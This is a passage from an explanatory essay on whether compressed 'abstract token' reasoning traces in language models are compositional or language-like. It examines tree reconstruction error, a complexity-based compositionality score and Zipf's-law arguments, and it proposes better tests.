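TRE(x) = δ(f(x), v(p₁) ∗ v(p₂)),

where f(x) is the actual message or vector, v gives the representation of a part, ∗ is the rule for combining parts, and δ is a distance. The average error over all inputs is 0 if the code follows the rule perfectly.

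The result depends on the rule. If the rule is to write a symbol for the first digit and then one for the second, the positional code has an error of 0, while the best reconstruction of the holistic code gets an average of one symbol wrong per message. If the rule puts the second digit first, the holistic code's error falls to half a symbol. Andreas proves that if every input has a different description in terms of parts, some rule brings the error to 0, so researchers have to restrict the rule in advance.

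Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, deal with this problem by charging for complicated rules. For a given set of symbol strings W and the representations Z that they stand for, their score is

C = K(Z) / K(Z | W),

where K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it is given W. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe a set of hidden states. If a program can rebuild them from the traces with a simple rule and a list of corrections, using 100,000 bits in total, the score is 10. A holistic code would need a lookup table about as long as the original description, so its score would be close to 1.

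No method can compute these program lengths exactly, so a researcher would have to estimate them with compression methods. With abstract tokens, the hidden states also contain information from the question, so a trace that left out this information would get a lower score for being efficient. Giving the program the question as well as the trace, in both parts of the ratio, should reduce this problem.

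### Open-ended reasoning has no list of meanings

All of these measures except the complexity-based score need a known set of meanings. In an experiment with colored shapes, the researcher knows that a message should convey a color and a shape. For competition mathematics problems, nobody can say how many attributes a solution has or how far apart two solutions are, so there is nothing to correlate with the distances between traces.

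The message format is also a problem. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) notes that positional disentanglement assumes one symbol per attribute. But abstract traces vary in length, up to 128 symbols, so position 20 might be in the middle of one solution and at the end of another.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies tree reconstruction error to the vectors that language models compute for phrases, and uses each phrase's grammatical structure to divide it into parts. Abstract traces have no known grammar. The closest substitute is the verbal reasoning in the warm-up data, which could supply a list of steps for each problem. But the finished model is not given that reasoning and may solve the problem another way. A poor score could then mean either that the code is holistic or that the researcher compared it with the wrong steps.

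Elmoznino and colleagues don't need a list of meanings because they use the model's own hidden states as the meanings. Their score can show that a code has simple structure without showing what any symbol means, so an overseer could not use the score to translate the code.

### Does a power law make it a language?

Ramji and colleagues' other evidence for a language is that their symbol frequencies roughly follow a power law, similar to Zipf's law for words, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank. They suggest that the model reuses some symbols for common concepts and reserves others for rare ones. When they skipped the warm-up, the frequencies looked less like a power law.

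Shuffling every trace would leave these frequencies exactly the same. Whatever they reveal about the symbols, they can't reveal how the symbols combine.

Random text can produce a power law too. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the psychologist George Miller made this argument in the 1950s. Suppose someone types at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, and each key is equally likely. Each additional letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many possible words of that length. A word's frequency therefore falls roughly in proportion to

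rank^(−log 27 / log 26) ≈ rank^(−1.01),

which is very close to Zipf's law, although none of the words mean anything.

Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Brita Elvevåg replied in 2010, in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, that the rank distributions of random and real texts are only roughly similar and that statistical tests can tell them apart. This is a good defense of the view that Zipf's law reflects something about human language. It gives less support to inferring that something is a language because it roughly follows a power law, since random typing does too.

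The typing argument does not apply directly to abstract tokens, because it concerns words separated by spaces, while Ramji and colleagues counted single symbols. If a model picked each of its 64 symbols with equal probability, they would all be about equally common. But uneven frequencies can easily arise even if the symbols carry no meaning. A language model gives each token a score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so modest differences in score become large differences in frequency.

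For example, suppose each of the 64 symbols gets a fixed random score from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. The most common symbol will typically be about 1.8 times as common as the second, 12 times as common as the 16th and 33 times as common as the 32nd. Zipf's law would give ratios of 2, 16 and 32. The rarest symbols would be much rarer than Zipf's law predicts, and Ramji and colleagues find that many symbols go almost unused when the vocabulary is large.

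A more informative test would check whether the model uses different symbols for different kinds of problems. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the most common symbol, F, is useful in many settings, but a symbol that appears everywhere could also be filler. Replacing each F with another common symbol would help decide between these explanations, because the answers should hardly change if F is filler.
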